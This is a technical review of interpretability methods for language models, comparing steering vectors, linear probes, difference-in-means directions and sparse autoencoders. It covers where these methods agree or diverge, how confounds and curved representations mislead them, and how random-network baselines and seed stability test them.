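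In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking the vector down with an SAE should turn up that concept's feature more often than chance would. Shukla tested this on 950 concepts from AxBench and a security benchmark called CryptoBench, using four steering methods and five layers of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. In each of the 20 combinations of method and layer, the matching feature was among the top 20 features for at most 0.4% of concepts, and no result was significantly above chance.

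That is a very low rate. For an SAE with 16,384 features, a common size for this model, picking 20 features at random would include the right one 0.12% of the time. That is about one concept in 950, and the best result in the study corresponds to about four in 950. Vectors computed by formula seemed to match some SAE features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most and were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

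Part of this failure may come from the decomposition. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that SAEs are trained on activations, while a steering vector is a difference between activations and looks quite different from one. The vector may also contain features with negative strength, which an SAE can't represent. A faulty decomposition could therefore miss a feature that is present. This objection is weaker against the result for gradient-trained vectors, because computing the angle between a vector and a feature's direction requires no decomposition.

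### Vectors trained to steer

A study of written reasoning compares directions and effects more closely. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor. They then steered the models to mention the cue in their reasoning. They built the steering vector in four ways:

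- The contrastive vector was a difference in means between the model's own answers that mentioned the cue and those that didn't.
- The synthetic vector was also a difference in means, but from sentences written to a template.
- For the specific optimised vector, gradient descent adjusted the vector until the steered model was likely to write a text that mentioned the cue.
- The generic optimised vector had a different target text, which resolved to consider any hints and named no particular cue.

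For the Stanford cue on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vectors had these cosines:

| Pair of vectors | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and synthetic | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Specific and generic optimised | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Any difference in means and any optimised vector (largest absolute value) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The standard deviation for random directions in these models is between 0.016 and 0.020. So even two averaging methods meant to capture the same thing can produce completely different directions, and the optimised vectors are almost unrelated to either. Yet on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all four methods raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's answers that mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points.

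The claim that different directions have the same effect is less well supported than this suggests, because the angles and the large effects come from different question sets. On GPQA, where Nguyen and colleagues measured the angles, the contrastive vector raised mentions of the cue in the 12B model by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. The two smaller models hardly responded to steering in most settings, so the methods agree there mostly in having little effect. A second comparison does support the claim. A vector built from a third question set, BBH, had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector and still worked on MMLU, though the two vectors came from different layers.

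A similar direction didn't guarantee an effect either. Contrastive vectors from Qwen-3.5 9B on different question sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, far above chance, but most had no effect on the questions they came from. Better detection didn't lead to better steering either. In the 12B model, a probe detected mentions of a hint about the grading code slightly better than mentions of the other cues on GPQA, yet that cue had the smallest steering effect.

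### Why do they disagree?

Mislabelled features explain much of the trouble with SAE detection. In AxBench, choosing the feature using labelled examples instead of the feature's own label closed about nine tenths of the gap between SAEs and differences in means. Bhalla and colleagues describe a feature labelled as references to coffee that was sometimes about beans. The labels that Liu and colleagues list are also hard to trust, because a feature for differing perspectives in relationships has a cosine of 0.54 with one for women's health issues in the workplace, while two features for vulgar language and profanity have a cosine of only 0.24.

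However, better labels did not improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing features by the texts that activate them may be the wrong criterion. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) cites Arad and colleagues, who recommend choosing features by their effect on the output instead. Many of the designated features in Shukla's search may not represent the concepts in their labels, so repeating the search with features chosen by either method could change the result.

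Another possibility is that the SAE splits one concept over several features. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding the closest neighbours of their selected features to the steering vector, with smaller weights. The success rate for making Gemma-2-2B's output less toxic rose by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points, but it fell when they added ten times as many features by rank alone. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), five SAE features together had a substantial effect on 16 of 33 prompts, compared with 10 for the best single feature, but each had at least some effect on 20.

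A difference in means can also combine several components. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a small SAE on differences between activations from unsafe and safe answers. They found that the averaged "unsafe" vector included components related to refusing requests, and that removing these changed the model's behavior.

Splitting does occur, but it can't explain Shukla's result on its own. If a steering vector were the sum of 25 equally strong features at right angles to one another, its cosine with each would be 1/√25, or 0.2. This is well above the best match expected by chance, so 20 of the 25 features would fill the top 20. A recovery rate near zero would require another cause, such as formatting differences that outweigh the concept or a failed decomposition.

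Many directions may also have the same effect, and a little calculus shows why. Let f(h) be the model's tendency towards some behaviour, and let g be the direction in which f increases fastest. For a small steering strength α,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α‖g‖ cos(g, v), if v has length one.

In this approximation, only the part of v that lies along g matters. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.2 with g and are otherwise unrelated, they have the same effect but a cosine of only 0.04 with each other. The highest cosine Nguyen and colleagues found between their averaged and optimised vectors was also 0.04. Vectors that look unrelated may therefore work through a small shared component, but they may also work by separate routes, and we can't determine which from the cosine between them. The approximation breaks down when steering is strong. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language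 Model Steering* (2026) reports that vectors equally well aligned with a target can produce different outcomes, and attributes this to the parts of the vectors at right angles to the target.

Finally, there may be no single direction to find. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) examines function vectors. Researchers extract these vectors while a model works through examples of a task, and adding them in other contexts makes the model perform that task. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A second kind of vector was more stable across formats, so the model does seem to represent something the formats share. Like the sentiment results of Du and colleagues, the near-orthogonality is evidence against one direction per concept but not against linear encoding, because a network could store the concept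 along a different straight line for each format.

When one method fails on a concept and another succeeds, the first may only have been applied to the wrong tokens or layers. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until small changes were made to the tokens and layers used for extraction.

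### Detecting, steering and removing a concept

A probe can detect a concept perfectly and still work poorly for steering. All the probes that Bhalla and colleagues trained were 100% accurate on training and test data, but steering with them needed large edits, often because they had learned something that only correlated with the topic. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes function vectors that steered models to the right answer more than 90% of the time, even though decoding them through the output matrix gave incoherent words.

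Removing a concept may require a different direction from those used to detect or steer it. In small tests on Gemma-2, a difference-in-means direction could both detect and steer refusals, but deleting it from the activations did not make refusals rarer, whereas deleting a probe's direction did.

The earlier example of a network with "happy" along v = (1, 1) and "cat" along (1, 0) shows how this can happen even when the encoding is perfectly linear. A text with happiness x and cat content y has the activation (x + y, x), and the weights w = (0, 1) read x. Deleting the direction w leaves (x + y, 0), in which happiness still affects the first entry and can pass for cat content. Deleting v does remove all the happiness, but it also turns the "cat" direction into (0.5, −0.5), so a text about cats now reads as slightly unhappy. The clean way to remove happiness is

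h − (w·h)v = (x + y, x) − x(1, 1) = (y, 0).

This uses the probe w to measure how much happiness there is and the steering vector v to subtract it, so even a perfect version of either would not be enough on its own.

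## How much agreement would the shared mathematics and data produce anyway?

A probe and a difference-in-means vector computed from the same labelled activations usually point in broadly similar directions whatever the labels mean, because one formula is a simple transformation of the other. An SAE feature will tend to agree with both if researchers chose it using the same examples. So the methods would agree to some extent even if the network did not store the concept along a straight line, or if the examples differed in something other than the concept.

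### From a difference in means to a probe

Suppose the activations with a concept and those without it form two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds. Their averages are μ₁ and μ₀, and they share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much activations vary in each direction within a class. If we take the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel because Σ is the same for both clouds. What remains is linear:

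log [P(concept | h) / P(no concept | h)] = w·h + b, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

This has the same form as the probe p = σ(w·h + b), so with enough data, training converges to w = Σ⁻¹v, where v is the difference-in-means vector. No other classifier, linear or not, separates these clouds better. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons.

If the variance is the same in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and w and v point the same way. Otherwise the angle between them depends on Σ. For v = (1, 1):

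| Variances along the two axes | Probe direction w | Cosine between w and v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | (1, 0.25) | 0.86 |
| 1 and 25 | (1, 0.04) | 0.73 |

The cosine can be much lower for other vectors and in more dimensions. But v·Σ⁻¹v is positive for any invertible covariance matrix, so under these assumptions the cosine is always positive, and a probe and a difference in means can never be at right angles.

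None of this requires the labels to mean anything. Suppose someone labels the activations by tossing a coin and then computes both vectors. Both are noise, but they come from the same noise. With many dimensions and enough examples to estimate Σ well, their cosine is about

d / √(tr Σ × tr Σ⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If half the dimensions have variance 1 and half have variance 4, this is 0.8, and if the variances are 1 and 25, it is 0.38. A cosine of 0.5 between a probe and a difference in means is far above the level for unrelated random directions, but it is hard to interpret until someone has shuffled the labels, rerun both methods and checked what cosine results.

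The way researchers train a probe can bring it closer still. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study a family of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v.

When λ is small, this direction is close to the best probe, and as λ grows, it approaches the difference in means, v. Penalising large weights has a similar effect on an ordinary probe. If training starts from zero weights with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first step of gradient descent is exactly along v, so a probe whose training is stopped early also resembles v.

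Some methods with different names give exactly the same direction. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) compares many ways of computing concept vectors in image models, including the difference in means, FastCAV and PatCAV. FastCAV subtracts the average of all examples from the average of the positive ones. PatCAV divides the covariance between activations and labels by the variance of the labels. With yes-or-no labels, a line of algebra shows that PatCAV equals the difference in means and that FastCAV is a positive multiple of it. Agreement among these three methods should therefore be counted as a single result.

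### Why a sparse autoencoder gives a similar direction

The shared mathematics and data can make an SAE agree with the other two methods, although the agreement looks more impressive because an SAE trains without labels. In the simplest case, a single feature is either on or off, and it is on for a minority of inputs. The activation is μ₀ when the feature is off and μ₁ = μ₀ + a when it is on. An SAE with one feature reconstructs each activation as b_dec + z·d, where d is the decoder direction. The reconstruction is perfect, with little activity, if b_dec equals μ₀, z is zero for the "off" inputs, and d points along a. Since a is also the difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀, both methods find the same line. If the feature is on for most inputs, the sparser solution sets b_dec to μ₀ + a and points d in the opposite direction along that line.

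Adding equal noise in every direction doesn't change this. Unequal noise tilts the decoder towards the noisiest direction, because reconstructing the noise reduces the error, and tilts the probe away from it. For example, if a = (1, 1), the noise variances are 1 and 4, and a rare feature is active only when it should be, the decoder points roughly along (1, 3.3) and the probe along (1, 0.25). The decoder's cosine similarity is then 0.88 with the difference in means but only 0.51 with the probe. A real SAE has thousands of other features that can absorb the noise, so this example probably exaggerates the decoder's tilt.

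In this toy case the agreement is deserved, because the network really does have a linear feature. Selection is more of a problem because it adds agreement either way. Researchers often look for the SAE feature that is much more active on the positive examples than on the negative ones. Ignoring the ReLU, the strength of feature j is e_j·h plus a constant, where e_j is its row of the encoder, so the difference between its average strengths is

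e_j·μ₁ − e_j·μ₀ = e_j·v.

Ranking features by the contrast examples is therefore roughly the same as ranking them by their dot product with the difference-in-means vector v, so the top-ranked feature resembles v partly because it was chosen that way. Chance can also add a lot to the resemblance. If v and all 16,384 features of an SAE lay within the same 25 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.7 by chance, far higher than if they were spread over the whole space.

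One of the SAE methods that Zaigrajew and colleagues test makes agreement almost certain. It averages the feature strengths z over the positive examples, subtracts the average over the negative ones, and multiplies the result by the decoder matrix. Because the decoder is linear, this gives

W_dec(z̄₁ − z̄₀) = v − (r̄₁ − r̄₀),

where r is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The better the SAE rebuilds activations, the closer this vector comes to v, even if none of the individual features means anything.

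Choosing the feature before looking at the contrast examples, for instance by its written label as in AxBench, avoids the selection effect but worsens detection.

### Reading a concept and expressing it

Neuroscientists had already run into the difference between w and v. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best way to read the brain signal is to subtract the second recording from the first, so the weights are (1, −1). But when the brain signal changes, the recordings move along (1, 0). Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the second electrode also picks up the brain signal.

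Haufe and colleagues call the reading weights a filter and the direction of movement a pattern. In their second example, the two classes differ only on the first channel, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, compared with 0.04 for the second. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best classifier uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first, and gives the second twice as much weight. This raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

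A filter w can be converted into a pattern by computing Σ_h w, where Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. If π is the share of positive examples, then Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)vvᵀ, and for the best linear probe

Σ_h Σ⁻¹v = (1 + π(1 − π) v·Σ⁻¹v) v.

The expression in brackets is a number, so the result points exactly along v. If a researcher converts this probe into a pattern and finds that it matches the difference in means, the match follows from the algebra and adds no evidence.

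In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested the distinction in image classifiers by adding concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. They compared versions of each image with and without the concept, and treated the resulting direction as the true one. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one type of network, the classifier's weights separated the images better, but the pattern was closer to the true direction. The comparison favours the pattern a little, because the "true" direction is itself a difference between activations, but using matched images removed most other differences.

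*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that an SAE's encoder reads a feature's strength and its decoder writes the feature back. Since probes read features and steering vectors write them, a probe should be compared with an encoder row and a steering vector with a decoder column.

Steering adds a vector to the activations, so a pattern ought to steer better than a filter. Sadeghi and Becker checked this in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by moving along their family of directions from the probe to the difference in means. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Directions with λ near the average variance detected truthfulness and sentiment best, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The directions that steered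 best were closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the probe-like direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe seemed to steer about as well, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute this largely to using different texts for detecting and steering. In a sweep over layers, directions nearer the difference in means steered better in 59 of 60 cases. A low cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore doesn't show that they represent different concepts.

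In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) tried to mathematically unite reading a concept and expressing it. A language model gives a word y a probability proportional to exp(h·u_y), where h is the final activation and u_y is a vector for the word. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore h·(u_queen − u_king), so the difference between the two word vectors can be used to read gender from h. The difference between the activations for "She is the" and "He is the" expresses gender.

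The angle between these two directions has no fixed meaning. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse of Aᵀ, all the dot products h·u_y stay the same. The model makes identical predictions, but the angles can change. Park and colleagues therefore propose a different inner product for word vectors,

⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹u′,

where C is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. They want concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, to be perpendicular, and they show that under certain assumptions this inner product achieves that. It also turns a reading direction r into the matching expressing direction, C⁻¹r.

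The theorem assumes that the concept has a linear representation among both the word vectors and the activations, so it explains how reading and expressing would fit together if the hypothesis were true, but it doesn't test the hypothesis. The perpendicular directions are also weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same near-right angles for nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and for word vectors from an untrained model. It also reports that words for joy are roughly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point the opposite way. Using this inner product is equivalent to multiplying each word vector by C^(−1/2) and taking ordinary dot products. The multiplication evens out the spread of the word vectors, which leaves most of them nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

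In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that steering a model by adding a probe's weights to an activation is a type mismatch, because the weights are a rule for measuring activations, not a change in them. They instead add the weights to the average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, and then find the activation that would produce this new average. In Gemma-3-4B, this changed verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains" with less effect on unrelated words. Their theory covers only the final layer, but researchers often steer in the middle of a model.

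### Two errors that linear methods share

The calculations so far concern methods that agree because of their formulas. The next two examples show that these methods can agree and still be wrong about how a network stores a concept. Both examples are invented, but researchers have reported curved encodings in real models.

Suppose a network stores the time of day on a circle of radius 1, with midnight at 0° and 8 a.m. at 120°. A researcher collects texts set at these two times and finds that their average activations are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87). The difference in means is v = (−1.5, 0.87), which is a chord of the circle. If the noise is equal in all directions, the best probe points the same way. An SAE trained on texts from every hour might have a feature that points from the centre towards 8 a.m., and its cosine with v would be 0.87. The probe separates the two sets of texts, and adding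 v to a midnight activation moves it exactly to 8 a.m. These results would meet most standards for having found a direction for lateness, even though the network stores time on a circle.

Half a step of steering reaches the midpoint of the chord, (0.25, 0.43), which has length 0.5. The true halfway time, 4 a.m., is at (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1, so the steered activation doesn't correspond to any time. A second full step from 8 a.m. should reach 4 p.m., but it ends up at (−2, 1.73), far outside the circle. The probe also can't distinguish 4 a.m. from 4 p.m., or 8 a.m. from noon. All three methods are right about the two times the researcher chose and wrong about the hours between and beyond them, so their agreement on those two times gives no information about the path between them.

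In the second example, linear methods miss a concept altogether. Suppose the network stores confidence as distance from the origin, with unconfident activations spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and confident ones around a circle of radius 2. The length of the activation then separates the classes perfectly. But both classes average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. The best logistic probe also has zero weights, because by symmetry no direction is better than its opposite, and so it predicts no better than chance. A researcher who used both methods would have two matching results suggesting, wrongly, that the layer doesn't represent confidence.

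An SAE would do slightly better here. Each of its features would tend to be a little more active on the confident examples, and their total activity would be clearly higher. But if the features were spread evenly around the circle, the differences would cancel when decoded. No single feature would represent confidence, so a researcher looking for one matching feature would probably miss it.

### When the examples are to blame

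Even if the network stores a concept linearly, all the methods can find the wrong line when the examples have a confound, something else that differs between the two sets along with the concept. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is mostly about men. A probe for French trained on such text could partly learn to detect men.

Suppose a concept moves activations along (1, 0) and the length of a text moves them along (0, 1). The positive examples have one more unit of the concept than the negative examples but, by accident, also three more units of length. The difference in means is then (1, 3), and with equal variances the probe points the same way. An SAE might have perfect features for both the concept and length, but a search for the feature that differs most between the two sets would pick length. The length feature has a cosine of 0.95 with the difference in means,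 compared with 0.32 for the concept feature. All three methods agree, and steering along that direction mostly changes the length.

Here disagreement can be a useful warning. If length varies a lot within each set, say with a variance of 9, the best probe is (1, 0.33). Its cosine is 0.95 with the concept's true direction but only 0.6 with the difference in means. The probe can discount length because some short examples have the concept and some long ones don't. But if a template fixes the length within each set, the probe relies on length even more than the difference in means does.

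Testing on new examples from the same source doesn't reveal the problem, because they have the same difference in length. Collecting more of them makes the direction more stable, but not correct. A researcher needs a second dataset in which the suspected confound is absent or reversed. If the positive and negative examples in that dataset have the same average length, the difference in means becomes (1, 0), and its cosine with the original vector is 0.32. If the negative examples are three units longer, it becomes (1, −3), and the cosine is −0.8. A second dataset in which the positive examples are again longer would give nearly the original vector, even if it were collected independently. To meet Schupbach's requirement, the new data have to differ from the old in the feature on which the rival explanation depends.

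Scherbakov and colleagues took several such precautions with their stories. For each concept, the generating model wrote a shared setting, then wrote both versions from it. The researchers also built vectors from stories that excluded one language, genre or generating model, and tested the vectors on the excluded stories. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every test, so the vectors are unlikely to depend on features such as English vocabulary or the peculiarities of one generating model. But every story for a given concept began from the same one-sentence description, so a confound in that description could have gone undetected in all these tests.

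They then searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages of web text for the strongest matches to each vector, and had a language model check the results. For each of the three model families, the checking model confirmed at least one match for all 1,036 concepts and at least 64 matches for 920 or more of them. This is better evidence because people had written much of that text for other purposes. But it doesn't show how often the vectors respond to texts without the concept, which is how a partial confound would probably appear.

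The wording around the examples can also affect the results. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that these gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, though the directions steered about equally well overall. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on Gemma, removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompts reduced the effect of the difference in means from 0.56 to 0.19. They computed and tested their truthfulness directions on a single dataset, TruthfulQA, and caution that truthfulness probes often transfer poorly to other datasets.

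New datasets can expose a confound, but they don't remove the assumption of straight directions. In the clock example, texts about midnight and 8 a.m. in another language or genre would give the same chord.

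## Do sparse autoencoders discover sparse features or impose them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that features are straight directions and that only a few are active at once, and some types of SAE enforce this sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest feature strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so finding only k active features is no evidence about the network. More informative tests check whether a sparse description fits real activations better than unstructured data, and whether the same features return when the SAE changes. The evidence so far suggests that activations have sparse structure, but that some of it comes directly from the text, and that individual features depend heavily on the SAE.

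### Which concepts can a feature pick out?

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the encoder as a projection. It first computes a list of scores, v = W_enc h + b_enc, with one score per feature. It then replaces v with the nearest point in a set S that depends on the type of SAE:

g(v) = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖².

For a ReLU SAE, S contains every list without negative entries. For a TopK SAE, the lists in S also have at most k positive entries. A JumpReLU SAE, which sets any score below a learned threshold to zero, combines the ReLU projection with a second projection onto lists of zeros and ones. If the scores are (3, 2, −1, 0.5), ReLU gives (3, 2, 0, 0.5), JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 gives (3, 2, 0, 0), and TopK with k = 1 gives (3, 0, 0, 0).

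The projection determines where in activation space a feature can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK feature must also be among the k highest-scoring features to be active, which suits concepts that lie at different angles from the origin. But k is the same for every input, as if all concepts had the same number of dimensions.

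A concept can fail the flat-boundary condition even when the network stores the underlying quantity linearly. Suppose a network stores temperature along one direction, with cold at 1, lukewarm at 2 and hot at 3. No single threshold picks out lukewarm. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that one ReLU feature can separate a concept only if the smallest convex region around it doesn't overlap the smallest convex region around everything else. For a group of features that must all be active together, the convex region around the concept only has to exclude the other points. A feature for "warmer than cold" and another for "cooler than hot" can therefore isolate lukewarm together. These theorems establish which features could exist, but they don't predict which ones training will find.

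Hindupur and colleagues tested their account on data where the concepts were known clusters of points. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features identified an outer cluster perfectly. For a cluster nearer the origin, which no straight line separates from the rest, their F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) never exceeded 0.5. TopK features did about equally well on both clusters, but not very well on either. Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other types adjusted how many features they used.

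The results on real activations were similar. In small language models trained on an artificial grammar, ReLU and JumpReLU features matched the parts of speech imperfectly, and the best sparsity setting differed between them. TopK also needed a different k for each part of speech. In DINOv2, an image model, all three types of autoencoder had features that were often active together across different classes of photograph.

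Hindupur and colleagues also designed a fourth type, SpaDE, whose features respond to an activation's distance from a learned point. It identified both of the two-dimensional clusters perfectly, and it also identified several image classes, including tench and French horn. The standard SAEs had therefore missed concepts that another unsupervised method could find in the same activations. But SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and the artificial clusters suit that assumption well.

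### What happens to a curved concept?

An SAE can rebuild a curve accurately without any of its features revealing that the curve exists. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways this can happen, and the earlier example of a network that stores the time of day on a circle illustrates both. Midnight is at (1, 0) and 6 a.m. at (0, 1). If the SAE's constant term is (−1, −1), two features along the axes can rebuild every hour:

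(cos θ, sin θ) = (−1, −1) + (1 + cos θ)(1, 0) + (1 + sin θ)(0, 1).

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call this capture, meaning that a small, fixed group of features spans the whole curve. Both features are active at almost every hour, but the first is strongest at midnight and the second at 6 a.m. A researcher who read only the texts that most strongly activate each feature would label them "midnight" and "6 a.m." and miss the circle they span together.

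The SAE could instead tile the circle with 24 features, each active only near its own hour. Every label would be accurate, but no single feature would show how the hours are arranged. The sparsity would come from the SAE, because the network stores two numbers that are nearly always active, while each of the SAE's 24 features is usually inactive.

To see which SAEs capture shapes well, the researchers first trained TopK SAEs on mixtures of 48 known shapes, from line segments to Möbius strips. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features per input. With fewer, they split each shape among unrelated features. With many more, redundant features overlapped along the same shape, which the researchers call dilution.

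They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, where concepts such as years, days, colours and temperatures form curves. All five needed far more features to reconstruct a curve well than its dimensions required. Among the features for years, some were active only on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. TopK SAEs divided the days of the week by angle and ReLU SAEs by flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' account predicts.

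Researchers can partly recover the curves by looking for groups of features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues measured which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other, adjusting for how often each is active. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias. Comparing the features' directions worked much worse, because features for the same concept can lie on opposite sides of a circle and so point in opposite directions. The researchers regard grouping features as a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of concepts.

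As with the clock, a probe, a difference in means and an SAE feature could all find the same direction for Wednesday, whether the model stores the days of the week around a circle or along seven unrelated directions.

### Would an untrained network give the same result?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many regions at once. In the paper's example, a probe on a randomly initialised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.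 The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and checking whether the trained network's result stands out. With twenty randomised versions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, which is just below 0.05.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on the activations of Pythia language models with SAEs trained on the same models after the learned weights were replaced with random ones of similar size. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each word's usual vector with fresh random noise, so that no word had a consistent representation.

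A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature. Each explanation was scored on how well the model could use it to judge which words activated the feature. In the largest model studied, these scores were similar for the trained and randomised networks and near chance for the control, but in the smallest models the trained network scored higher. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar for the two networks. Another common score, how well a network predicts text from the reconstructed activations, can't be used for this comparison because an untrained network predicts badly even from its original activations.

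What did separate them was how widely a feature's activity was spread over different words, measured as

entropy = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t,

where p_t is the share of the feature's activity on word t. A feature that is active only on "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In randomised networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. High entropy isn't a sign of quality on its own, however, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

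The SAEs may still have found something real in the untrained networks. Any given word is rare, so text is already sparse before a network processes it. If the input is x = Dz, with few nonzero entries in z, multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients along new directions. An SAE could recover the words even though the network has learned nothing. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found that a random network can make unstructured data look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more. SAEs often reconstructed the control's activations much less well, which suggests that they can't impose a good sparse description on everything.

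Random SAEs provide a different baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained but fixed part of the SAE at random values. These are their results for one type of SAE, with 73,728 features, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
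| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well a single feature, chosen with labelled examples, classifies concepts such as sentiment or a person's profession. Chance accuracy is 0.5. With so many features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. Explanation scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed close to random.

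Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is too strong. Across 30 comparisons, the trained SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at classification in 21 and at editing in 20. The baseline that did best is also less random than it sounds. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction r, which still permits

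d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to r. A feature could therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real concept, some thirty times the typical cosine between random directions in that model. The completely fixed dictionaries are a cleaner test, and they rebuild activations much less well. But each fixes only half of the SAE, so training can still adapt the other half. The modest gaps in the other scores do show that a good score is weak evidence for any particular set of features. Some scores may not even track training: *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) followed SAEs through training and found benchmark scores that fell as training went on.

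Passing these tests would still not confirm the shared assumption. A result that differs from those of randomised networks shows that training made a difference, but a trained network with curved concepts would also give different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the deeper problem as non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well. The clock is a small example, since it can be described with either two features or 24.

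### Do different SAEs find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs did.

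The features that do recur seem to be the important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while unstable ones were mostly active on rare details of wording. Even the unstable features reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds, so different SAEs can represent the same subspace using different directions within it.

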